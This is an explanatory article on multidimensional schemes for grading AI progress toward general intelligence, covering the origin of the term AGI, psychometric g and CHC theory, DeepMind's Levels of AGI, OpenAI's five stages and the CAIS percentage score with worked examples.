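# Multidimensional frameworks for grading AI progress toward general intelligence

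## What these frameworks try to measure

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across the range of cognitive (not physical) tasks, such as reasoning, language, memory and perception. "General" distinguishes it from software that does one kind of job, such as a chess engine or a spam filter. AI companies name AGI as their goal and forecasters try to predict when it will arrive, but the people who use the term disagree about what would count as reaching it. Since 2023, several research groups have tried to replace the single threshold with a scale or a set of scores.

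### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used the term "advanced artificial general intelligence" in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper on how new technologies might upset the military balance. He meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and can replace a human mind in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations, such as managing a mine or planning a battle. These systems did not have to be conscious or copy the brain's design.

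The term reached AI researchers through Shane Legg, a researcher who did not know of Gubrud's paper. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities, and Goertzel thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that he emailed friends for alternatives, and Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel dates this to "2002 or so", while *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) gives 2001. The earlier date is more likely, because Legg co-authored the 2026 paper and Temple University's *Artificial General Intelligence*, an introduction to the field, also dates the start of work on the book to 2001.

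Goertzel preferred "artificial general intelligence" to "strong AI", the phrase that the futurist Ray Kurzweil then favoured. He thought the opposite term, "weak AI", needlessly insulted the people who built existing systems, and philosophers already used "strong AI" for a claim about whether machines have minds. He also liked the echo of "general intelligence", psychologists' name for what IQ tests aim to measure. The term has therefore been linked to the psychology of human intelligence since the field began using it.

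### From a finish line to a scale

Goertzel and Pennachin's book described AGI as AI with some self-understanding and "autonomous self-control", able to solve many kinds of complex problem and to learn to solve new ones. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". These definitions differ because a system could readily learn to solve new problems and still do most jobs worse than the people who hold them.

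Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, reviewed nine prominent definitions and found gaps in most of them. Alan Turing's test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine's text from a person's, has in practice often shown how easily people are fooled. OpenAI's definition leaves out abilities with no clear economic value, and it seems to require that a system be deployed, which law or custom may prevent even when the system is capable. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed five tests, including cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, which would require a robot body. A system that fails some of these tests may well fall short of AGI, but passing all five would not prove that a system is AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that that year's chatbots were already AGI, because they could discuss almost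 any topic and carry out many tasks they had not been trained for. Morris and colleagues replied that a system must be reliable as well as broad.

So in 2023, respectable definitions supported both the view that AGI already existed and the view that it would have to be able to cook. Definitions still differ almost as widely. When OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that AGI had arrived or was close, Musser noted in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that AI had met some of the older definitions years before and still fell short of others. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) also complain in *A Definition of AGI* of a "constantly moving goalpost", because people revise the criteria each time a machine masters something that once seemed to take human intellect.

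Better wording might fix some of these problems, but a yes-or-no test would still give the same result for a system that is nearly there and one that has barely started, without showing what either lacks. Morris and colleagues borrowed a solution from driving automation, which engineers grade in numbered levels. The levels let regulators and manufacturers discuss a partly automated car without first agreeing on what counts as a "real" self-driving car. A comparable scale for AI places the rival definitions of AGI at different points, with Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's near the bottom and OpenAI's near the top.

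### Performance, generality and autonomy

A grade may measure how well a system performs, how wide a range of tasks it can do, or how independently it acts. A system can score high on one of these and low on another, though talk of "powerful" AI tends to conflate them. A pocket calculator, for example, is better at arithmetic than any human but can do nothing else. Musser describes the first large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, as barely articulate but general.

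Researchers grade performance with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that many systems attempt so that their results can be compared. A raw score, such as 70% correct, means little alone, because the questions may be easy or nearly impossible. Researchers therefore give the same tasks to a defined group of people under the same conditions. This group's scores form a human baseline, and a system's percentile is the percentage of the group it outperforms. Percentiles show how a system ranks but not how far its score is from other scores, and once it beats everyone in the sample, further improvement doesn't change its percentile.

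A system's rating depends a good deal on which people it is compared with. Morris and colleagues compare it with adults who have the skill in question, so for writing English they count only people who are literate and fluent in English. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished at least upper secondary school, given the same instructions, answer format and access to tools as the AI system. Hendrycks and colleagues refer to "a well-educated adult". A program that plays chess about as well as a middling club member would be near the 50th percentile among club members but much higher among adults in general, most of whom seldom play. The same program could therefore be correctly rated at the 50th percentile in one scheme and the 95th in another.

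Generality is harder to define because it requires deciding which tasks count and how many of them a system must be able to do. Morris and colleagues leave both questions open, though they reasonably expect the required share to be very high but below 100%, since no human is good at everything either.

Autonomy is how far a system acts without a person directing or approving its steps. It depends partly on the system's ability and partly on what its deployer allows. The same model might summarise documents when a user asks, or run for days with access to email and a bank account. Both the 2018 charter and Goertzel and Pennachin's book include autonomy in their definitions of AGI. Morris and colleagues treat it separately, arguing that people may build a very capable system and choose to give it little autonomy.

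### What psychologists mean by general intelligence

Psychologists have spent more than a century studying which abilities make up general intelligence in people. In a chapter for the OECD, Kyllonen traces this work to Charles Spearman, who in 1904 analysed how scores on different mental tests are correlated. People who do well on one test tend to do better than average on others, even when the tests have little obvious in common. *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* ranks this pattern among the most replicated findings in psychology.

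An invented example shows what psychologists do with the pattern. Six people take four tests, each marked out of 20.

| | Vocabulary | General information | Number series | Pattern puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 15 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Ben | 10 | 10 | 13 | 15 |
| Chloe | 11 | 13 | 11 | 9 |
| Dev | 7 | 9 | 11 | 9 |
| Elif | 10 | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| Farid | 7 | 5 | 8 | 8 |

Ana scores above the average of 10 on all four tests, and Farid scores below it on all four. Ben and Elif have similar scores on the two verbal tests but very different scores on the other two. The correlation coefficient measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It is 1 when they have a perfect positive linear relation and 0 when they have no linear relation. Vocabulary and general information correlate at 0.82, and so do number series and pattern puzzles. Correlations between a verbal test and a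 reasoning test are lower, from 0.32 to 0.41, but still positive.

Factor analysis explains the correlations among test scores using a smaller number of unobserved quantities, called factors. It models each person's score on a test as a weighted sum of that person's standing on the factors, plus a remainder specific to the test. Each weight is called the test's loading on that factor. If the factors are independent, the correlation between two tests equals the sum of the products of their loadings on each shared factor.

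Suppose that all four tests share one general factor, that each pair also has its own factor, and, for simplicity, that all tests load equally on the general factor and all load equally on their pair factors. A verbal and a reasoning test then share only the general factor. Their correlations average about 0.36, so the loading on the general factor must be about 0.6, because 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Tests within a pair correlate at 0.82, and pair-factor loadings of about 0.67 account for the difference. Under these assumptions, the general factor accounts for a little over a third of the differences in scores on any one test, and the pair factor for a little under half.

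The general factor is called *g*. Studies of *g* need a lot of data. McGrew (2023), in *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, analysed 46 tests taken by 1,618 people aged 14 to 19. The tests' loadings on *g* ranged from 0.25 to 0.86, and the analysis also found ten broader groupings of tests.

The two pairs in the invented table correspond roughly to the best-known division in the field. Raymond Cattell and John Horn distinguished crystallized intelligence, the acquired knowledge that shows up in vocabulary tests, from fluid intelligence, the capacity to reason through unfamiliar problems. They later added other broad abilities, including visual processing and processing speed. In *Human cognitive abilities* (1993), John Carroll reanalysed more than 460 data sets and arranged the results on three levels. According to *Giftedness*, a review of theories of high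 ability, the bottom level had over 70 narrow abilities and the middle level had eight broad ones, including fluid and crystallized intelligence, memory and learning, and visual and auditory perception. The top level was *g*.

Carroll's broad abilities looked much like Cattell and Horn's, and McGrew set out a combined framework in the late 1990s. The name Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, or CHC, dates from 1999, when the test author Richard Woodcock agreed on it with Horn and Carroll so that teams working on two intelligence tests for the same publisher could use the same terms. McGrew, who worked with both Horn and Carroll, likens the result to an arranged marriage. Most major intelligence tests given one to one now follow CHC, although critics have objected that some of the data supporting the theory came from tests designed around it. The list of broad abilities has kept growing, and *The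 Precipitous Decline in Reasoning and Other Key Abilities with Age* reports that some experts now accept as many as 20.

The merger hid a serious disagreement about *g*. Horn regarded it as a statistical abstraction with no counterpart in the brain. Carroll thought it might reflect something biological that affects how quickly and efficiently a person processes information, though he conceded that it could be "a mathematical artifact". The correlations between test scores cannot settle the question, because they could come from a single underlying capacity, from many small processes that different tests draw on in overlapping combinations, or from abilities that strengthen one another as a child grows. McGrew therefore distinguishes the statistical *g*, which an analyst can compute from any suitable set of scores, from any mechanism that may produce it.

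The middle level of the hierarchy has been the more useful part for grading AI because it lists things a general intelligence ought to be able to do and is backed by a great deal of data on people. Hendrycks and colleagues based their ten-part AGI score on it. Burnell and colleagues also use ten headings, but drew them more widely from cognitive science and neuroscience.

### Uneven scores and the trouble with totals

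*G* describes how people differ from one another. People's scores on different tests correlate, so a person's vocabulary score partly predicts how they will do on pattern puzzles. Spearman's finding does not imply that a computer program that does well on one test will do well on another. Suppose a program scores 20, 20, 9 and 4 on the four invented tests. It outperforms all six people on vocabulary and general information, two of the six on number series, and nobody on pattern puzzles. Researchers call scores that are very high on some tests and very low on others a jagged profile. Real systems have had jagged profiles from the start. Morris and colleagues judged that the leading language models of September 2023 could write short essays and simple code as well as a typical skilled adult, but were much weaker at mathematics and factual accuracy.

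The invented program's four scores add up to 53, and those of Ana, the best of the six people, add up to 52. The program therefore ranks first, even though Ana is better at half the tests and has no weak spot. A grader could accept that ranking as fair, penalize the program's low score of 4 more heavily, or report the scores side by side without adding them. Research groups have made different choices. Whether a grading method is sound also depends on whether a test built for people measures the same ability in a machine, and whether a program should take it with or without its usual tools, and research groups disagree about both.

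A system's total score may not show how dangerous it is. Morris and colleagues warn that the order in which a system gains abilities may matter for safety, for example if it becomes strong at chemical engineering before it becomes strong at ethical reasoning. Two systems might also gain the same number of points in a year, one by reading images better and the other by remembering what it learned last month and working for days unsupervised. These gains are equally worrying if risk follows overall capability, but if risk depends on particular dimensions, such as autonomy or long-term memory, the total could hide the change a regulator most needs to see.

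## Levels of performance and generality

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published their Levels of AGI scheme in 2023 and revised it as recently as September 2025. The scheme grades a system by how well it performs most tasks compared with people skilled at them, and labels it either narrow or general, without calculating a total score. The grades are easy to remember, and other researchers have borrowed them freely. But anyone assigning a grade must first make several decisions that the paper leaves open.

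### Six principles

The team based the scheme on six principles drawn from its review of earlier definitions. The first is to judge a system by what it can do, regardless of its internal processes, so a system doesn't have to think like a person or be conscious to count as AGI. This choice is largely practical, because scientists have no agreed test for consciousness, while anyone can check whether a program has solved an equation. The team allows that measurements of a model's inner workings might matter to later definitions if researchers learn to make them.

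The second principle requires both breadth and quality. The third covers cognitive tasks. Physical skill makes a system more general but isn't required for AGI. A machine might need a body to learn some things about the world, but the body would then be a means of reaching AGI, not part of its definition. The third principle also requires metacognitive abilities, which concern a system's own thinking and learning. A general system must be able to learn new skills, because its developers can't prepare it for every use in advance, and it should ask a person for help when it needs it.

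Under the fourth principle, a system qualifies by showing that it can do the tasks, even if it is never deployed. The fifth is ecological validity, which means that test tasks should resemble things people do and value in real life, including things with social or artistic value but no price. This may mean giving up some tests that are popular mainly because a computer can mark them. The sixth is to prefer a series of levels to a single endpoint.

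The fourth and fifth principles can conflict. Morris and colleagues rate DALL-E 2, an image generator from 2022, as Expert because its pictures are better than most people can draw. They add that it may be only Competent in practice, because most users struggle to write prompts that produce its best pictures. The paper recommends grading a system's potential, which would support the Expert rating, but it also recommends approximating performance in ordinary use, which would support the Competent rating.

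### The grid

Performance runs from Level 0 to Level 5, and each level has a narrow and a general column. A narrow system handles a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while a general one handles "a wide range of non-physical tasks", including metacognitive ones. The examples below are the paper's own from 2023, and the team calls their placements approximate.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems | General systems |
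|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software, compilers | Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU and other simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Google Assistant, Watson, toxicity detectors; leading language models on some tasks | None yet |
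| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, Imagen, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None yet |

Mechanical Turk, at Level 0, is a marketplace through which software passes small jobs to human workers, so it is general but isn't AI. SHRDLU, a program from the early 1970s, followed typed instructions about toy blocks. AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence better than the world's top scientists. A general system at Level 5 would be an artificial superintelligence (ASI).

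The leading language models appear twice because they were Competent at a few tasks but only Emerging at most, which put them at Level 1 as general systems. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes the scheme as placing the models of the time at Competent narrow AI and at no level of AGI, but the general column lists ChatGPT as Emerging AGI. Whether Level 1 should be called AGI is partly a matter of taste. According to the paper that introduced the scheme, Competent AGI comes closest to what most earlier writers meant by the term, and reaching it may change society quickly.

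The levels are very unevenly spaced. Level 1 has no percentile and covers every general system from one that matches a novice to one just short of the median skilled adult, so a model could improve a great deal without changing its grade. All the general systems of 2023 fell in that band. The upper levels are hard to measure in practice. Only about one in a hundred skilled translators is above the 99th percentile, so a tester would need several hundred translators to locate that threshold with any confidence, and a similar sample for every other task.

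### One system, three grades

Suppose a tester has tried a system on ten tasks and compared it both with adults who have the relevant skill and with adults in general.

| Task | Percentile among skilled adults | Percentile among all adults |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 99 | 99 |
| Mathematics problems | 99 | 99 |
| Writing code | 99 | 99 |
| Summarising reports | 95 | 99 |
| Essay writing | 92 | 97 |
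| Science questions | 91 | 98 |
| Reading engineering drawings | 45 | 80 |
| Negotiating a contract | 40 | 70 |
| Learning an unfamiliar game | 30 | 30 |
| Running a month-long project | 15 | 55 |

Under the paper's rule, a system must reach a level's threshold on most tasks. If "most" means more than half, this system is an Expert AGI, because it reaches the 90th percentile of skilled adults on six tasks out of ten. But Morris and colleagues expect to require much more than half, though they hesitate to set a specific figure such as 90%. If the requirement were nine tasks out of ten, the system would miss even the Competent threshold and drop two levels to Emerging AGI.

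The list of tasks matters as much as the share. Translation, summarising and essay writing all use language skills, so a tester might reasonably merge them into one task. The same system then has strong results on four tasks out of eight, which is not most of them, so its rating falls to Emerging even under the lenient rule.

The grade also depends on the comparison group. Compared with adults in general, the system is above the 50th percentile on nine tasks, which makes it a Competent AGI under the strict rule. The scheme specifies skilled adults, a choice the writer Benjamin Todd defends in *Do we already have AGI?* by arguing that employers hire specialists for most jobs, not people picked at random. Yet the paper's Expert rating for DALL-E 2 compares it with "most people", and professional illustrators might have been harder to beat. The skilled-adult standard is also difficult to apply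 to some tasks, such as playing a game for the first time, because nobody is already skilled at them.

The paper also leaves open whether some tasks should be required. If learning new skills is one of them, as the paper's emphasis on metacognition suggests, the system's poor result on the unfamiliar game keeps it at Emerging AGI no matter how well it does on other tasks.

Developers can lower the stakes of a grade by publishing more detail with it. Morris and colleagues recommend that they report a model's full mix of levels in its model card, the document that describes a new model to its users. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) goes further and proposes profiles and metrics to describe how uneven a model's abilities are. Burnell and colleagues, also at DeepMind, keep separate scores for different abilities.

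### Why the scheme has no test

An official list of tasks with a pass mark would settle most of these questions. Morris and colleagues decline to supply one because they consider the job immensely complex and want people from other organisations and disciplines to take part. They suggest that such a test might cover language, mathematics and logic, spatial reasoning, dealing with other people, creativity and learning new skills. Some tasks would be open-ended or interactive, so a person might have to judge the results. Morris and colleagues would consider borrowing tests from psychology, but only after checking that each one suits a machine.

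The stronger argument in "Levels of AGI" is against any fixed list of tasks, because nobody can write down everything that a general intelligence could do. The paper instead proposes a "living benchmark", with an agreed procedure for adding tasks. To deny a system a level, testers would only have to find things that people can typically do and the system can't. Awarding a level would take longer and could never be quite conclusive, but after enough searching, any undiscovered failures would be too specialised to matter in practice. This is sensible as far as it goes, but it is hard to combine with the allowance that a system may fail some tasks and still pass, unless someone says how many failures are too many. The September 2025 revision still doesn't give that number.

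If testers add harder tasks to a living benchmark each year, a system could lose its level without getting any worse, and one year's Competent AGI might not be comparable with the next year's. Testers could rerun old systems on the new tasks if those systems were still available. A fixed list of tasks avoids this problem but creates a more serious one for a scheme meant to measure generality. Developers can tune a system to the list, and a good score is then weak evidence of how well the system performs on other tasks.

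Another weakness of the generality axis is that it has only two values, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised this in 2025 and proposed five levels for AI agents instead, based on the breadth of tasks an agent has mastered. The original grid classes Siri as narrow and ChatGPT as general, but does not define where a system that slowly grew from one into the other would cross the boundary. Five levels would capture more of that growth, but a tester would still need to know which tasks to count.

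### Where percentiles run out

Some narrow systems have already reached the top of the percentile scale. The chess program Stockfish was at Level 5, the highest level, in 2023, so stronger versions cannot receive a higher grade. General systems would face the same limit, since "ASI" would describe both a system that narrowly beats the best person at each task and one that is vastly better.

A percentile can't express how good a system is at something no person has done, because there are no human scores to rank it against. Morris and colleagues imagine a superhuman system that talks with animals or decodes thoughts from brain signals. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) mentions an existing case from mathematics, an AI-generated proof that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of a fluid under an outside force, can become infinite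 in a finite time.

Genewein and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote the levels paper, respond by setting a higher threshold. To count as ASI, a system must reliably outperform groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and it must finish in perhaps a tenth of the time. These hypothetical experts have only the technology of 2010. The definition fixes a date because people become more capable as their tools improve, and a group with unlimited time and technology could match any ASI by first building one of its own. This definition leaves more room between the best individual and ASI, but nobody can run the comparison it requires.

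Genewein and colleagues also point to the Legg-Hutter score, a measure that doesn't rely on comparison with people. It is an agent's average performance over all tasks that a computer could simulate, with simpler tasks counting for more. Each extra bit in the shortest program that describes a task halves the task's weight. The score doesn't level off at human ability, but no one can calculate it exactly because there is no general method for finding those shortest programs. They use it to support the idea that intelligence forms a continuum, not to grade actual models.

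### How later work has used the levels

DeepMind's safety researchers have made the most substantial use of the levels. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) plan for Exceptional AGI, a system that matches at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. (They chose the word "Exceptional", which the levels paper then adopted in place of "Virtuoso".) This level helps set the scope of their plan, which includes chatbots, agents, systems with concepts that unaided people don't easily understand, and some forms of AI research by AI. They leave superintelligence for later because they think AI abilities are unlikely to make large sudden jumps, so researchers should be able to foresee the new risks.

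A later plan from the company behind the levels paper describes its choice of Level 4 as illustrative. It states that different severe harms depend on different capabilities, so no single level marks the point where the dangers begin. The plan relies on tests for particular dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks, to decide when a model needs safeguards against misuse. The levels play a much smaller part in this plan than in the levels paper, which associates new risks with each level.

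Other writers have used the scheme to say where AI stands. METR's *AGI*, a 2025 briefing from a group that tests AI models, puts ChatGPT and Gemini at Emerging AGI. Todd agreed in early 2026 that no model had reached Competent AGI. Models at the time could complete several-hour coding tasks at an expert level, but he judged them worse than almost anyone at managing work that takes more than a couple of days. Genewein and colleagues also consider current models superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough, and conclude that the first AGI will be superhuman at many tasks from the start. These are all informed judgments, because the benchmark that the levels paper calls for doesn't exist.

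The definitions of the labels have also changed. Genewein and colleagues equate Competent AGI with "median human-level" performance on most cognitive tasks, and place AGI at about the level of the median individual today. The original threshold is the median *skilled* adult, which is much higher for tasks the median adult can't do, such as writing code or translating Portuguese. Shane Legg, who helped to write both papers, has used a different scale. According to The Decoder's article *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he defines minimal AGI as an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI would cover the whole range of human thought, including developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies, and superintelligence would go beyond that.

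The paper that introduced the levels of performance and generality gives autonomy a separate set of six levels. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a report for decision-makers, instead describes the performance and generality levels as a progression along an autonomy axis, which can mislead policy readers about what they measure.

### OpenAI's five stages

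OpenAI showed staff its own five-stage scale in July 2024, and Bloomberg then reported it. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists the stages as Chatbots, Reasoners, Agents, Innovators and Organizations. According to PYMNTS, a business news site citing Bloomberg's report, Reasoners solve problems as well as a person with a doctorate, Agents can spend several days acting on a user's behalf, and Innovators can develop innovations. At the final stage, AI does the work of a whole organisation. OpenAI's leaders told staff that its systems were at the first stage and close to the second.

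These stages describe jobs, whereas DeepMind's levels describe how well a system does a job. That makes OpenAI's ladder easier to picture but harder to apply. Apart from the comparison with a doctorate, it includes no group of people to measure against, and the published descriptions don't specify how many fields a system must cover. A system that works for days and gets its task wrong could still arguably count as an agent. The size of the organisation in the final stage is also unclear, since an organisation may have five members or fifty thousand, though the stage resembles the large expert groups of Genewein and colleagues more than the individual people of DeepMind's Level 5.

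Axios said that neither company's five levels mention AI acting without human direction. It overlooked DeepMind's separate autonomy levels and understated OpenAI's third stage, since a system that works for days on a user's behalf must make some decisions alone.

The larger difference is that DeepMind's performance levels must be reached in order, since any system that beats 99% of skilled adults at a task also beats 90% of them, but AI may not take on OpenAI's roles in the order listed. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, argues that rival definitions of AGI might all have been met at about the same time if abilities had risen evenly, but that with jagged systems there could be long gaps between them. OpenAI's stages have the same problem. By 2025 AI had already found faster algorithms for multiplying matrices, which is work for an Innovator. Yet the models that Todd assessed in early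 2026 still struggled with jobs lasting more than a couple of days, which an Agent, one stage lower, should be able to do.

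## One percentage from a model of human abilities

DeepMind's levels have no agreed list of tasks. In October 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US research organisation, and 32 co-authors published a list that assigns points to tasks. A system's points add up to its AGI score, from 0% to 100%. Hendrycks and colleagues gave 27% to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and 57% to GPT-5, released in August 2025. Like DeepMind's grades, these percentages depend on many choices about what to test and how much each test should count, although they look more exact.

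### The adult and the ten abilities

In this scheme, a system counts as AGI if it at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth and depth of its abilities. The comparison is with one person, so a system doesn't need the combined knowledge of every doctor, lawyer and engineer. The score excludes physical skills and specialised job skills, and it isn't meant to forecast automation. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly once treated AGI as AI that could earn $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues object that a product can earn billions without being intelligent, as the iPhone did.

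They took ten broad abilities from CHC theory, gave each one 10 points, and divided those points among narrower abilities.

| Ability (10 points each) | Narrower abilities and their points | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture (2 each) | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Letters and words (1); reading comprehension, writing, English usage (3 each) | 6 | 10 |
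| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus (2 each) | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Induction (4); deduction, theory of mind (2 each); planning, adaptation (1 each) | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Visual (4); text, sound, links between senses (2 each) | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Associations (4); gist of stories and events, exact recall (3 each) | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluency (6); avoiding made-up answers (4) | 4 | 4 |
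| Visual processing | Perception (4); making images and video (3); visual reasoning (2); spatial scanning (1) | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech recognition (4); voice (3); speech sounds, rhythm, musical judgment (1 each) | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Ten simple tasks, such as reading, arithmetic and reacting to a signal (1 each) | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Three of the ten abilities concern memory. Working memory holds information while a system uses it, storage keeps new information for later sessions, and retrieval accesses knowledge the system already has. The ten broad abilities are weighted equally, but the narrower skills within them are not. Planning and moving a mouse pointer quickly are each worth one point, while transcribing speech is worth four.

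### How a grader awards the points

The scheme is a set of task descriptions that people use to grade a system by hand. For each narrow ability, the paper describes what a system should be able to do and gives examples, often with a pass mark. To test visual working memory, a grader might show the system the film *Wicked* and ask who took credit for making a character levitate. To test image generation, the grader might ask for a picture of an amplifier knob numbered from 1 to 11.

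Many pass marks refer to public benchmarks. A model qualifies for both arithmetic points if it scores above 95% on GSM8K, a set of word problems. It qualifies for two speech points if it transcribes clear recordings with a word error rate below the human rate of 5.83%. Hendrycks and colleagues usually treat such results as necessary but not sufficient, because a model can do well on a dataset without mastering the task behind it. For some abilities, including arithmetic, they accept a benchmark result as sufficient if the model passes checks for memorisation. They advise graders to reword questions or write similar ones in case a developer has trained the model on the originals.

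This makes the scheme more durable than a fixed dataset. Graders can adopt better tests as they appear, and a developer can't earn 100% just by tuning a model to one set of questions. But the scheme leaves a lot to judgment. The paper acknowledges that some descriptions are more precise than others, and people are expected to publish their own estimates for readers to assess. It doesn't report how closely independent graders agree, so a three-point gap between models graded by different people would be hard to interpret.

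The score also depends on the rules for partial credit. Each branch of mathematics has two steps. In algebra, for example, a model earns one point for problems at the level of the SAT, the US college entrance test, and another for competition problems. In vision, a model could make considerable progress without gaining a point. Visual perception gives two points for proficiency at any one of five tasks and four points for all five, so a model that goes from one task to four gains nothing. Visual reasoning gives no partial credit. A model must score above 80% on each of five benchmarks, which cover spatial puzzles, mental rotation and folding, reading charts, judging physical actions and telling the time from a clock face.

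The standard of comparison varies as well. For speed and fluency, a system has to match a typical well-educated adult. For science and history, it needs the top score on Advanced Placement exams, which American high school students take for college credit. That score often puts a student at about the 80th percentile or higher of test takers. Full marks for induction require the 90th percentile.

### From a logic puzzle to seven points

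GPT-5's score for on-the-spot reasoning shows how the rules work. The paper defines this ability as solving new problems that learned habits alone can't handle.

| Narrow ability | Points | Test and pass mark | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | 2 | 86% on LogiQA 2.0, the human level | 2 |
| Induction | 4 | Pattern puzzles in words (2) and in pictures (2); for each, 1 point from the 50th percentile and 2 from the 90th | 2 |
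| Theory of mind | 2 | Human-level scores on two benchmarks, 87.5% on FANToM and 85.4% on ToMBench | 2 |
| Planning | 1 | 90% on both Natural Plan and PlanBench BlocksWorld | 1 |
| Adaptation | 1 | Fewer than 15 errors on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test | 0 |

In one sample deduction puzzle, Mark either went to the gym or visited his teacher last night. If he drove, he didn't go to the gym. He would visit his teacher only with an appointment, and he had none. So he went to the gym, which means he didn't drive. A model that answers 86% of such questions correctly earns both deduction points, provided it hasn't memorised the questions and still succeeds when the grader rewords them.

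To test induction, Hendrycks and colleagues use Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles in which a person works out the rule behind a grid of shapes and picks the missing shape. They wrote two private sets, each with a picture version and a version described in words. For each format, they average the model's percentile relative to a human population across the two sets and award up to two points. Because the puzzles are private, outsiders can't repeat this part of the grading exactly.

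The paper doesn't show how GPT-5's two induction points divide between words and pictures. Khoja and Hiscott (2025) report in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that models did worse than most people on the picture version of a Raven's test, but the best models beat most people on a text version of the same problems. So GPT-5 probably earned two points for words and none for pictures. A person at the 60th percentile in both formats would earn one point for each and get the same total, despite a quite different pattern of ability.

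Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe. In one sample question, Mary picks up a can of Pringles in a supermarket, and the chips inside are mouldy. Answering correctly requires recognising that Mary doesn't know this. A sample planning problem asks for a 14-day trip with four days in London, five in Bucharest and seven in Reykjavik. Direct flights connect London with each of the other two cities, and the traveller must meet a friend in Bucharest between days 10 and 14. The solution is to start in Reykjavik and go through London to Bucharest, counting each travel day towards both cities.

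GPT-5 earned the points for both abilities but failed adaptation. In the card-sorting test, a person sorts cards by an unstated rule and learns only whether each choice was right. The rule then changes without warning, and the person has to notice the change and find the new rule. GPT-5 got no point for this, so its total was 2 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 7.

### What the extra thirty points consist of

GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4. Its largest gain was in reasoning, with seven points, followed by mathematics and auditory processing with six each. Khoja and Hiscott list images, audio, a longer context window and mathematics as the main improvements, which leaves out the largest one. (A context window is the amount of material a model can take into account at once.)

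At least 12 of the 30 points required GPT-5 to handle images or sound: four in visual processing, six in auditory processing, and two in working memory. GPT-4, as graded, could handle neither, so these points reflect new inputs and outputs as well as any deeper change in how the model works. The longer context window did not raise the score for text working memory, where both models had full marks for remembering and rearranging short lists. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, it helped with reading long documents, a gain counted under reading and writing.

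GPT-5 did not improve in three abilities. Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories. In retrieval, both were fluent but often made things up. In speed, both read, wrote and calculated quickly but failed the other seven tasks. GPT-5 answered in its "Auto" mode, in which the system chooses how long to think before replying, and thinking time counts against it in the speed tests. A setting that allowed more thought might raise its reasoning score and lower its speed score, so graders would need to use one setting throughout.

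The first version of the paper gave GPT-5 58%, and *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) repeats that figure. However, the summary table behind it lists five points for working memory, while the detailed breakdown lists only four: two for text, one for vision and one for links between senses. Correcting this brings the total to 57%, the figure on the Hendrycks and colleagues project page. One point matters little as a measure of progress, but the discrepancy shows how easily a hand-compiled total can shift.

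### Where the scheme leaves human psychology

The paper has a real link to human testing. Kevin McGrew, who set out the combined CHC framework in the 1990s, is a coauthor, and the paper names a corresponding CHC ability for most of its tasks. But it doesn't name one for theory of mind, planning, adaptation, voice quality or avoiding made-up answers, which together account for 11 points. Most of these are reasonable things to expect of a chatbot, but the century of research on human test scores doesn't directly justify including them. The paper also merges some CHC abilities. Its speed category, for instance, combines processing speed with reaction time and some movement speed.

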